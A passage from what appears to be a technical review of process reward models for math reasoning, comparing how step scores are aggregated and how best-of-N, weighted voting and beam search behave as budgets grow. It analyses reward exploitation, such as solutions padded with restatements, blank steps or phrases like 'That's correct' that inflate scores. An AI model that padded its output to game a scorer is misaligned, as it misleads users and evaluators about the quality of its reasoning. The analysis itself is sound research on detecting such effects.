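| Step 11 | 0.33 | 0.048 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Seven steps of restatement cost nothing under the last-step rule and add 0.23 to the mean.

Both examples reach the right answer, so they show that search can find worthless steps with high scores, but not that it loses accuracy. Even a PRM that predicted success perfectly would not discourage this filler, because it would give every step after a right answer a score of 1. Snell and colleagues chose the examples by hand and report repetitive endings only in some cases. In others, search produced solutions of only one or two steps. The last-step rule permits both because it does not directly account for length.

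In a third example, the rule helps a correct solution. The solution uses a sound method to find the point on a line equally far from two given points, and it gets the right answer, (8, −2). Several of its early steps score between 0.01 and 0.03, so it would score very low under the minimum or the product, but its last step scores 0.39. That step is just the words "That's correct", and it raises the score from 0.36 to 0.39. One small rise is weak evidence that such words increase the score, but a policy can write them just as easily after a wrong answer.

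The last-step rule thus favors confident endings, and earlier steps matter only insofar as they affect the PRM's final score. The mean favors padded solutions, wherever the padding appears. A run of closing phrases can raise the score under both rules if the PRM scores them highly.

### When the last score already reflects earlier errors

Defenders of the last-step rule can reply that the last score can still reflect earlier errors, even though the rule ignores earlier scores, because the PRM computes it from the whole solution. If the last score were the exact probability that the answer is right given the full text, the earlier scores would add no information, because they depend only on parts of the same text.

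The reply is sound if the PRM accurately predicts success on the solutions that search selects, and not only on ordinary samples. Snell and colleagues trained their PRM on solutions sampled directly from the policy, which probably contain few endings with repeated sign-offs and several blank steps. The fall from 0.90 to 0.64 on blank steps suggests that the PRM's predictions were less reliable there.

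Earlier scores can help when the last one is unreliable, because their errors are partly different. A jump from 0.10 to 0.95 might be a real correction or a mistake by the PRM. If the PRM's predictions were exact, the next score would on average equal the current one, so a solution at 0.10 would reach 0.95 at most 0.10 / 0.95, or about 10.5%, of the time. Frequent jumps of this size among ordinary samples would suggest that the PRM is making mistakes.

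Search makes a large late rise in score harder to interpret. With 16 independent continuations from the same point, the chance that at least one makes a genuine jump could be as high as 1 − 0.895¹⁶, or 83%, and search then keeps that one. A large late rise in the selected solution can therefore occur even with a perfect PRM, so someone has to read the solution to find out whether it corrected the error.

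The reply also assumes that only the final answer matters. A predictor of success should give a high last score to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Even an accurate estimate of the chance of a right answer is therefore the wrong measure for a user who needs a valid proof. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on solutions from ProcessBench that had right answers but faulty steps. In the 94 from the MATH problem set, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, trained on Monte Carlo labels, found the faulty step 12.8% of the time. A PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K found it 50% of the time.

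## How training labels decide which rule works best, and how much reported gains move

Published comparisons of the aggregation rules have produced conflicting results. Lightman and colleagues found the product and the minimum about equally good, while Snell and colleagues got better results from the last step's score than from either. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to the PRM's training labels. They argue that the product and the minimum suit correctness labels, while the last step's score suits Monte Carlo labels. The evidence supports a weaker version of this explanation, in which labels affect which rule works best but the policy and the choice of test problems can have a larger effect.

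### What the labels teach a PRM about final steps

Labels also affect how much a PRM learns about the last step of a wrong solution. In PRM800K, the labels stop at the first wrong step, so every correct solution has a labeled final step, but a wrong solution has one only if its first error is there. *VersaPRM* applies the same cutoff to labels from a judging model. Its training data contain 36,935 solutions with no error and 47,163 with at least one.

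If one faulty solution in six has its first error in the final step, the PRM trains on about 45,000 final steps, of which 82% are correct, although only 44% of the solutions are free of errors. The training data includes no final steps from solutions that went wrong earlier, so the PRM's scores for such steps are extrapolations.

Monte Carlo labels cover more of the steps that follow an error. Zhang and colleagues also cut each solution after the first step labeled 0, but if one completion repairs an error, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1 and the next steps stay in the data, sometimes up to the wrong answer. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and found that when the Monte Carlo labels misplaced an error on problems the completing model usually solved, they tended to put it too late.

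Hard and soft Monte Carlo labels also suit different rules. If each of eight completions from a step succeeds with probability p, the soft label averages p, but the hard label equals 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one completion succeeds | Average soft label | Average hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.999 |

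A sound step on a hard problem might have p = 0.30. After three such steps, the product is 0.3³ ≈ 0.03 for a PRM that has learned soft labels exactly, and 0.942³ ≈ 0.84 for one that has learned hard labels. On sound steps, hard labels therefore behave more like correctness labels, which may be why Wang and colleagues could use the minimum with Monte Carlo data. But a wrong step with p = 0.30 gets the same high score.

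### The first comparisons

Snell and colleagues trained their PRM on soft Monte Carlo labels, with which the product and the minimum should do worst. In their best-of-N tests, the last step's score did beat both. Earlier work had favored the minimum, and they suggested that their soft labels explained the difference. But they had only one PRM, so they could not separate the effect of the labels from that of the language model or the policy.

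*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) came closer to a controlled test, comparing seven rules on 500 MATH problems with PRMs built on the same family of mathematical language models. The last-step rule did not do very well with PRMs trained on the human labels of PRM800K, but did much better with those trained on Monte Carlo labels from *Math-Shepherd*.

The last-step rule also worked much better with a hybrid PRM trained on both PRM800K's step labels and labels for whether whole solutions had the right answer. The whole-solution labels let the PRM learn from the final steps of wrong solutions. So the last-step rule's weakness with human labels probably comes at least partly from those labels stopping at the first error, and more complete labels could repair it.

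The results for *VersaPRM* fit this pattern too. Its labels judge whether each step is correct, and using the minimum step score worked better overall than using the mean or the last step's score, in both best-of-N and weighted voting.

### Eleven PRMs under three rules

Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, on seven benchmarks, and had eleven PRMs choose among them. They report that the last-step rule did significantly better than the others for several PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, and that the trend was the opposite for human labels and labels from a judging model. Their full averages are more mixed. (Bold marks the best rule for each PRM.)

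| PRM | Training labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** |
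| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a judging model | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a judging model | 68.5 | **69.3** | 69.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | Not specified | **65.0** | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Not specified | **65.6** | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Whole solutions only | 58.8 | 61.6 | **62.5** |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Whole solutions only | 58.9 | 62.0 | **63.0** |

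The fairest comparison is between Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, because Zhang and colleagues trained both from the same language model. As the explanation predicts, the last-step rule is the best of the three for the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels and the worst for the one trained on human labels. But it is not the best rule for any of the other three PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. For Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B it is the worst, though the three rules score within 0.4 points of each other.

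Zhang and colleagues also tested the same two PRMs on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter policy and on Chinese-language benchmarks. The next table gives the last-step rule's score minus the better of the product and minimum rules' scores.

| Problems and policy | Monte Carlo labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Seven benchmarks, 7B policy | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Seven benchmarks, 72B policy | −0.2 | −0.8 |
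| Chinese benchmarks, 7B policy | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Chinese benchmarks, 72B policy | +1.0 | +0.9 |

Labels alone don't decide which rule works best. If they did, every number would be positive for Monte Carlo labels and negative for human ones. On the seven main benchmarks, Monte Carlo labels do shift the comparison in favor of the last step. On the Chinese benchmarks, the two PRMs behave similarly, and changing the policy shifts the numbers for both by more than a point.

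The two EurusPRMs vary the most across aggregation rules, by up to 4.1 points. Using the last step's score works worst by a wide margin, even though these PRMs derive step scores from a model trained only on whole solutions, which might seem to favor that rule. A plausible reason is that they treat a step's reward as the change in a running estimate for the whole solution, so the last score covers only the last change. If so, choosing a rule requires knowing both the training labels and what quantity the PRM outputs at each step.

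### How one benchmark moves an average

Each average gives all seven benchmarks equal weight, so a large swing on one can decide the result. MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, has the largest swings. The results below are for four PRMs choosing among solutions from the 72-billion-parameter policy, with the last-step score first and the product second.

| PRM | MMLU STEM | Average of all seven | Average without MMLU STEM |
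|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 67.1 → 83.4 | 66.6 → 69.4 | 66.5 → 67.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 71.7 → 84.6 | 67.5 → 69.3 | 66.8 → 66.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 66.7 → 76.3 | 67.7 → 69.2 | 67.9 → 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 74.9 → 79.7 | 69.3 → 69.5 | 68.4 → 67.8 |

For RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, the product beats the last step by 2.8 points on average, and 2.3 of those points come from MMLU STEM. For RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, the whole advantage comes from MMLU STEM. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd, dropping this benchmark changes which of the two rules wins.

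The last-step rule may do badly here because of the answer format. The last step of a multiple-choice solution may contain little more than a letter, and a PRM trained on ordinary mathematics problems has few such endings in its training data. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Without MMLU STEM, the results for the 7-billion-parameter policy fit the label-based explanation better. Three of the four PRMs with Monte Carlo labels do best with the last step, although Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B does so by less than 0.1 points, and the PRM with human labels still does best with the minimum. But this is weak evidence, because it depends on removing a benchmark that didn't fit the explanation after seeing the results. With the 72-billion-parameter policy, only Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd clearly does best with the last step once MMLU STEM is removed.

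Small benchmarks also affect reported gains. On Minerva Math, which has only 272 problems, changing the rule from the product to the minimum raises the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K from 37.1 to 39.7, or seven more problems solved. Those seven problems account for more than half of that PRM's 0.7-point gain in the overall average.

### One headline gain under three rules

The main result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is its gain over majority voting, which returns the most common of the eight answers without using a PRM and averages 66.2.

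| Rule | Average | Gain over majority voting | Benchmarks won against majority voting | Lead over the best other PRM of up to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 67.6 | +1.4 | 7 of 7 | 2.7 |
| Minimum | 67.1 | +0.9 | 7 of 7 | 1.5 |
| Last step | 66.1 | −0.1 | 5 of 7 | 0.5 |

The spread between the rules, 1.5 points, is slightly larger than the gain itself. Zhang and colleagues did not pick the product to flatter this PRM. They used it for every PRM in their main comparison, following Lightman and colleagues, and it suits a PRM whose labels a judging model has checked. But a single rule for all is not neutral either, because it handicaps the PRMs that work better with another. If each PRM uses its own best rule, the lead over the closest competitor is 2.0 points instead of 2.7. (Choosing the best rule on the test problems themselves flatters every PRM a little, so a fair comparison would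 choose it on separate problems.)

The aggregation rule can change which training data look better. The Qwen PRM trained on human labels scores 64.9 against 64.3 for the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels when step scores are multiplied, but 64.7 against 65.4 when only the last step's score is used.

The gain also varies with the policy and the budget. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B chose among solutions from the 72-billion-parameter policy, it scored 69.9 with the product, compared with 70.2 for majority voting. Excluding MMLU STEM turns this 0.3-point loss into a 1.0-point gain. In a test with 64 samples from the smaller policy, the PRM averaged 56.1 and majority voting 56.3. That test also used a partly different set of benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the extra samples caused exploitation.

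Two teams can get different results from the same PRM and the same rule. Ding and colleagues tested many of the same PRMs with the minimum, on fresh samples from the same 7-billion-parameter policy. On four benchmarks that both teams used, EurusPRM-Stage2 was 2.7 points below majority voting in Zhang and colleagues' results and about half a point above it in Ding and colleagues' results. New samples alone seem unlikely to cause a gap that large. The teams may have divided the solutions into steps differently or computed this PRM's unusual step scores differently.

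### Right answers with wrong steps

All these comparisons count a chosen solution as correct if its final answer is right. This is a problem for judging PRMs, because a policy can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had people check a random sample of their policy's solutions that reached the right answer. A substantial share contained errors, and the share was larger for harder problems.

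Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a hard problem. Two reach the right answer, but each contains a wrong step. The other six reach wrong answers, and one of them contains an error that no available PRM detects. A PRM that detects the wrong steps in the first two solutions gives both a low score and selects the solution with the undetected error. A PRM that misses the wrong steps may select one of the first two instead. Best-of-N counts that selection as a success because the final answer is right, so the PRM that misses the wrong steps looks better.

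Results from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained PRMs on different labels and measured best-of-8 accuracy, using the product, and the ability to find the first error in ProcessBench. (The F1 score in ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without.)

| Training labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 average | ProcessBench F1 |
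|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two measures rank the labels in opposite orders. The best-of-8 differences are small enough that they may be partly due to chance, but the differences in finding errors are too large for that. The gap in finding errors is wider still on 259 solutions from the difficult Omni-MATH problem set that reach the right answer but contain faulty steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd found the first faulty step in 1.2% of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K in 28.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in 56.0%.

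Measuring only answer accuracy also affects comparisons between rules. A solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step loses under the minimum if the PRM gives that step a low score. It can still win under the last-step rule, and answer accuracy counts that choice as a success. Such comparisons understate the value of the minimum for a user who needs valid reasoning as well as a right answer.

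Four of the eleven PRMs often give the final step their lowest score, so a good result under the minimum does not prove that a PRM checks steps carefully. Two of the four, the EurusPRMs, still score about 4 points higher with the minimum than with the last step, so the solutions in which an earlier step has the lowest score evidently make a large difference.

### Picking one solution or counting votes

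The choice of rule usually matters less when search uses weighted voting. Liu and colleagues compared the minimum, the last step and the mean on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. They used each rule both to pick the highest-scoring solution and to weight votes.

| Method | Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, no PRM | 86.8 | 87.6 |
| Highest total, minimum | 83.0 | 87.4 |
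| Highest total, last step | 84.4 | 87.6 |
| Highest total, mean | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| Weighted voting, minimum | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| Weighted voting, last step | 87.0 | 87.6 |
| Weighted voting, mean | 86.8 | 87.6 |

With Skywork-PRM-7B, the choice of aggregation rule changes accuracy by 2.8 points (14 problems) when search returns the highest-scoring solution, but by only 0.4 points (2 problems) under weighted voting. All three rules do worse than majority voting when search returns the highest-scoring solution, as one would expect if search were finding solutions that the PRM scores too highly.

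The choice of aggregation rule hardly matters with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the PRM's training data, from which a judging model removed wrong steps labeled as right. That filtering should make high scores more trustworthy. But under weighted voting all three rules match majority voting exactly, so the results are stable partly because the PRM adds almost nothing to a plain count of the answers.

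A little arithmetic shows why voting dampens the effect. Suppose the right answer has a solutions with an average total of u, and the most popular wrong answer has b solutions with an average total of v. The right answer wins if

a × u > b × v.

When 40 solutions reach the right answer and 20 reach the wrong one, the wrong answer wins only if its solutions' average total is more than twice as high.

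The same arithmetic works against the PRM when most solutions are wrong. Suppose 20 correct solutions each have eight steps scored 0.95, and 30 solutions that share a wrong answer each have eight steps scored 0.80.

| Rule | Sum for the right answer | Sum for the wrong answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, last step or mean | 20 × 0.95 = 19.0 | 30 × 0.80 = 24.0 | Wrong answer |
| Product | 20 × 0.66 = 13.3 | 30 × 0.17 = 5.0 | Right answer |

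The product spreads the totals further apart than the minimum does, so in weighted voting a modest difference in step scores can overturn a majority. This may explain why, in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the product worked well in weighted voting across all the PRMs and the minimum worked well in best-of-N. Only the order of the totals matters in best-of-N, so a wider spread doesn't help by itself. In voting, the product also gives extra weight to short solutions.

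*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* found that weighted voting was the better of the two methods overall, and suggests exploitation as a possible reason. Its policies were weak by later standards and its PRMs were trained only on the easier problems, so PRM errors may have been unusually common.

### More recent PRMs and other subjects

Ding and colleagues changed the Monte Carlo labels themselves, in a way that makes them better suited to the minimum. A raw estimate is low on a hard problem even if the step is sound. They therefore divide it by the completing model's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1:

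label = min(c / s, 1).

Here c is the model's success rate from the step and s is its rate from the start. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time and its success rate is still 30% after a sound step, the step's label is 1 instead of 0.30. A wrong step that cuts the success rate to 12.5% gets a label of 0.42. Ding and colleagues use this correction close to the first error and hard labels elsewhere.

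The better of the two PRMs, which had more training data, averaged 70.1 on four benchmarks using the minimum step score, compared with 68.7 for majority voting. It matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B without using labels from a judging model. The advice to avoid the minimum with Monte Carlo labels therefore applies mainly when the labels are raw success estimates. When the labels correct for problem difficulty, the scores are closer to judgments of the step.

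Research teams still aggregate step scores differently. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* multiplies the step scores from its reproductions of *SCAN* and *Math-Shepherd*, although both original teams used the minimum and Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. Its comparisons with these PRMs therefore reflect the choice to multiply scores as well as the training method.

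Other results suggest that the choice of aggregation rule is sometimes unimportant. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last step's score with the product of the step scores in best-of-8, using a PRM trained without supervision.

| Policy | Last step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.1 | 42.1 |

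Using the last step's score never does worse, but results on the individual benchmarks have uncertainties of up to 1.8 points, so establishing an advantage would require a larger test.

For problems that combine images and text, *Grounding the Score* (2026) tested five aggregation rules in best-of-8 with two large policies. The geometric mean, which removes the product's direct length effect, gave the best or near-best results across model sizes and benchmarks.

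The plain mean has performed less well outside mathematics. On questions about tables, *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) found that giving more weight to the final steps improved on the plain mean by 1.1 to 4.6 percentage points across four datasets. The paper's explanation is that many steps in these solutions don't affect the answer, and their scores obscure those of the steps that do. The comparison did not include the minimum.

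*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compared the minimum and the mean in reinforcement learning on medical questions, with all other settings the same. With the mean, the PRM's reward approached its maximum of 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained policy's. With the minimum, accuracy rose above the untrained policy's and stayed there. The paper attributes the difference to extra high-scoring steps, which offset weak steps in the mean. A policy can learn to add such steps during training but not during search, so the two rules may differ less in best-of-N.

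## Pruning at every step: beam search as the budget grows

Beam search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions after every step. With 256 beams and a width of 4, it keeps 64 of the 256 each time. PRM errors can affect which solutions survive in every round, and the search now uses the aggregation rule to compare unfinished solutions.

### Running totals

Suppose the PRM gives a partial solution one low score, at step 2.

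| After step | Step score | Running minimum | Running product | Newest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.97 |

As with finished solutions, later steps can raise the newest score but never the running minimum or product. If the 0.40 is a false alarm, ranking by the minimum or product permanently penalizes a correct solution. If it marks a real error, ranking by the newest score ignores it one round later, and a misleadingly high score for step 3 can put the flawed solution ahead of a sound rival.

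Under the product, the solution can still regain its rank, because its rivals' products may fall faster over later steps. A rival that scores 0.80 at every step leads 0.64 to 0.38 after step 2 but trails 0.33 to 0.34 after step 5. Under the minimum, the rival stays ahead unless one of its steps scores below 0.40.

If 64 other candidates rank higher in round 2, the search deletes the solution under any of the three rules. Ranking by the newest score therefore lets a solution recover from a false alarm only if it survives that round.

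The rules also agree more often than they appear to in the table. Continuations of the same partial solution share all their earlier scores, so the product and the newest score rank them in the same order and can disagree only about continuations of different partial solutions. The minimum can leave continuations tied: after the step that scored 0.40, one that scores 0.45 and one that scores 0.97 both have a minimum of 0.40, and the search has to break the tie some other way.

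The product's bias toward short solutions mostly disappears during pruning, because all unfinished candidates in a round have the same number of steps. It returns when the search compares finished solutions with unfinished ones. Candidates with the same number of steps can still be at different points in the problem, depending on where the step boundaries fall.

Published searches differ in which score they use for pruning. Snell and colleagues use the newest step's score. This suits a PRM that predicts success, because only the final answer earns a reward, so the predicted future reward is also the predicted total. Dalal and colleagues also use the newest step's score, although they describe their PRM's output as the probability that a step is correct. The PRM baseline in *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) uses the minimum score over all steps so far.

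A search may use one rule to prune and another to make its final choice, as in the tests by Liu and colleagues, and a mismatch can waste part of the budget. If it prunes by the newest step score but makes its final choice by the lowest step score, it may spend many rounds extending solutions whose scores recovered after a low step, then reject them at the end.

### One bad score among thousands

In the earlier illustration, 1 complete solution in 1,000 was wrong but outscored every right one, and 256 samples had a 23% chance of including such a solution. Suppose the same rate applies to every candidate that beam search ranks. With 256 beams and 15 steps, the search ranks 256 × 15 = 3,840 candidates. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is badly overscored is 1 − 0.999^3,840, or about 98%.

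Best-of-256 also produces 3,840 step scores if each solution has 15 steps. But only 256 of those scores affect the result under the last-step rule, whereas in beam search every step score can affect what the policy generates next.

Such a candidate at first takes only one of the 64 surviving places, so the search can still solve the problem. The damage depends on how its continuations score. The PRM processes the whole text each time, so it may keep missing a flaw that it missed once. If every continuation also gets an inflated score, the flawed line holds 4 places in the next round, then 16, then all 64. With the other width that Snell and colleagues tried, √N, a budget of 256 leaves 16 survivors with 16 continuations each, and the flawed line can fill every place in one round instead of three.

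After a takeover, all the finished solutions share the same flawed beginning. Weighted voting cannot fix this, because no correct solutions are left to outvote the wrong ones. In best-of-N, a misleading solution cannot multiply this way.

Real candidates, however, are not independent, because four continuations of one partial solution share their earlier text and the policy often writes nearly the same next step several times. If the PRM's errors always came in groups of four, the search would have 960 independent chances of an error instead of 3,840, and the 98% would fall to 62%. Errors would occur less often, but each group would take four places at once.

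According to *Reward Under Attack*, current PRMs respond weakly to changes in style and unevenly to broken logic. Sixty-four phrasings of one flawed step may therefore provide little more than one independent score. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) removes some of these near-duplicates before the policy extends the remaining candidates.

The error rate also changes during the search. From the second round on, the policy continues only text that the PRM has already scored highly. Even if the rate is 1 in 1,000 on ordinary samples, it could be much higher on this text.

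### Gains on hard problems, losses on easy ones

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 problems from MATH, using weighted voting to choose the final answer in both methods. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google model that later models have far surpassed. Beam search was well ahead at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew toward 256, and it often ended up below best-of-N.

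Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, in which the policy writes up to three more steps before the PRM scores a candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but lookahead generally did worse than the other methods given equal compute. They see this as a sign of exploitation, since lookahead is the strongest optimizer of the three. But looking ahead three steps quadruples the compute per beam, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 beams, and this reduction alone could explain the result.

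The results by difficulty are better evidence. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the policy solved them in 2,048 attempts, and compared budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, but best-of-N did not. In the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. In the hardest group, no method made much progress.

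On easy problems, the policy already writes many right solutions, so search can add little and may mostly amplify the PRM's mistakes. On harder problems, right steps are rare, and guidance helps the policy find them. At high budgets, these gains and losses nearly cancel in the average over all problems. When the method and its settings were chosen by difficulty, 16 samples nearly matched best-of-N with 64, not counting the compute used to estimate difficulty.

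Some of the exploited solutions ended in filler like that in the published transcripts, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues did not test why, but the newest-score rule is a plausible reason for the short ones. In the transcripts, correct opening steps got scores such as 0.21 and 0.33, while a stated answer could score 0.90. A candidate that gives an answer in its first step can therefore outrank every candidate that starts carefully. A running minimum or product would not obviously help, since either would keep the careful solution's score at or below that of its low-scoring opening step.

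The loss on easy problems also occurs with other policies. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, sampled 32 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B. Best-of-N did worse than majority voting on easy problems and better on hard ones. Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly returns to promising partial solutions and extends them, also did worse than majority voting on the two easiest levels when a reward model selected the final answer.

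Li and colleagues also looked at the highest-scoring wrong solutions. For most problems, the answers in these solutions appeared fewer than five times among all the samples. Weighted voting in best-of-N protects well against such rare mistakes, but beam search weakens that protection because it can multiply a rare candidate before the vote.

### The PRM and the policy change the result

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with many more models. They used budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256, a width of 4, and PRMs with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, search guided by the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs improved substantially as the budget grew. Search guided by the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs still performed poorly, sometimes worse than majority voting. For those weaker PRMs, best-of-N usually worked better.

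Liu and colleagues attribute this to PRMs scoring text unlike their training data. When the search uses such a PRM's scores to select every step, it can enter a poor line of reasoning and stay there.

In Li and colleagues' results, whether beam search beat best-of-N depended on the policy. On MATH-500, beam search reached 73% with Qwen2.5-3B, against 61% for best-of-N with a PRM. With Llama3.1-8B, beam search reached 56% and best-of-N reached 62%.

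The size of the policy matters too. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that search-based methods worked better for small policies and best-of-N for large ones. They also defined difficulty by fixed success rates instead of dividing problems into five equal groups. Easy problems had a success rate above 50%, medium ones 10% to 50%, and hard ones below 10%. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 76.2% of the MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time, so equal groups would have put problems it nearly always solves among the harder ones.

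| Policy size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7 billion | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | Separate subtrees | Separate subtrees | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

Diverse verifier tree search, the "separate subtrees" method, splits N beams into N/M groups, where M is the beam width, and selects candidates within each group separately. With 256 beams and a width of 4, each of the 64 groups keeps the best of its four candidates. An overscored candidate can then take over only the 4 beams in its own group. A good partial solution cannot spread to other groups either, which may be why ordinary beam search does better on hard problems, where good beginnings are scarce.

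PRMs can also push a search toward solutions of a particular length. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B share a base model but were trained on different data, in which solutions averaged 237 and 333 tokens (words or parts of words), respectively. With the same policy and budget, searches guided by the Deepseek version produced nearly twice as many tokens. In one case study, the Mistral version gave high scores to short, wrong solutions. These resemble the one- and two-step solutions from 2024, but here the training data are a likely cause.

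A newer experiment, in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It fixed the policy at Qwen3-1.7B, kept four partial solutions per round, and varied the number of continuations of each from 4 to 12. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels did much worse than the paper's proposed PRM, and its results varied more with the number of continuations. A model trained only on final outcomes remained competitive, though the proposed PRM beat it by 4.9% with 12 continuations and the larger of two base models.

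These results show that beam search has no single budget at which it starts to fail. Replacing a good PRM with a poor one can flatten a rising curve over the same budgets.

### How much noise a beam can tolerate

Dalal and colleagues try to predict the turning point with the noise model introduced earlier, which has one right candidate among n, a quality gap Δ and noise σ. Their central lemma assumes normally distributed noise and gives a closer estimate of the bonus that the luckiest wrong candidate receives:

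B = σ × [a + 0.577 × (b − a)].

Here a is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/(n − 1), and b is the value it exceeds with probability 1/(e(n − 1)), where e is about 2.718. For 16 candidates, B is 1.77σ. The limit n̂ uses the simpler expression σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), which gives 2.33σ. This expression is accurate only for very large n, so n̂ is too low. When Δ is 2.33σ, n̂ is 16 candidates, while the fuller formula gives a limit of about 60.

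Dalal and colleagues derive a limit on beam width from the limit on candidates. In their version of beam search, each of k partial solutions gets k continuations, which makes k² candidates. A limit of n̂ candidates therefore gives a critical width of √n̂, rounded down. For example, a limit of 16 candidates gives a width of 4.

They also bound the chance that some wrong candidate outscores the right one:

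1 / (1 + (Δ − B)² / 2σ²), provided that Δ is larger than B.

With 16 candidates and Δ = 3σ, the bound is 57%, while the true chance under the same assumptions is about 13%. The right candidate can also stay in the beam without ranking first because, as Dalal and colleagues point out, pruning removes it only if enough wrong candidates outscore it to fill every place.

The next table works out that risk for a large pool with one right candidate per round and fresh, independent noise each time.

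| Share kept per round | Δ | Right candidate lost in one round | Lost within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2σ | 9% | 77% |
| One quarter | 3σ | 1% | 14% |
| One sixteenth | 2σ | 32% | 99.7% |
| One sixteenth | 3σ | 7% | 67% |

A small risk in each round adds up to a large one over a long solution, though real searches are safer because they usually have several right candidates per round. The table also helps interpret the losses on easy problems that Snell and colleagues reported in 2024. In that comparison, they kept the width at 4, so the search retained a quarter of the candidates at every budget. If the PRM's errors were independent noise, pruning would be no riskier at 256 beams than at 16, and the final vote would average out much of the noise. The fall in accuracy as the budget grew suggests instead that the PRM systematically overrates certain kinds of step, and that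 a larger search is more likely to find such a step and build many candidates on it.

Dalal and colleagues consider the noise independent because each candidate is sampled and scored separately. But a PRM that mis-scores a kind of argument will do so in every candidate where it appears. The effect on the ranking depends on which candidates share the error. Underrating all the candidates equally doesn't change their order, but if the PRM overrates a whole group of wrong candidates, the right one can rank below all of them, and the formula doesn't account for this shared error.

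Their experiments covered 5,975 questions in ten subjects, from mathematics to medicine, with three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the Math-Shepherd PRM with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, which needs no trained scorer. Candidates with lower perplexity ranked higher in the search. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Policy | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
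|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
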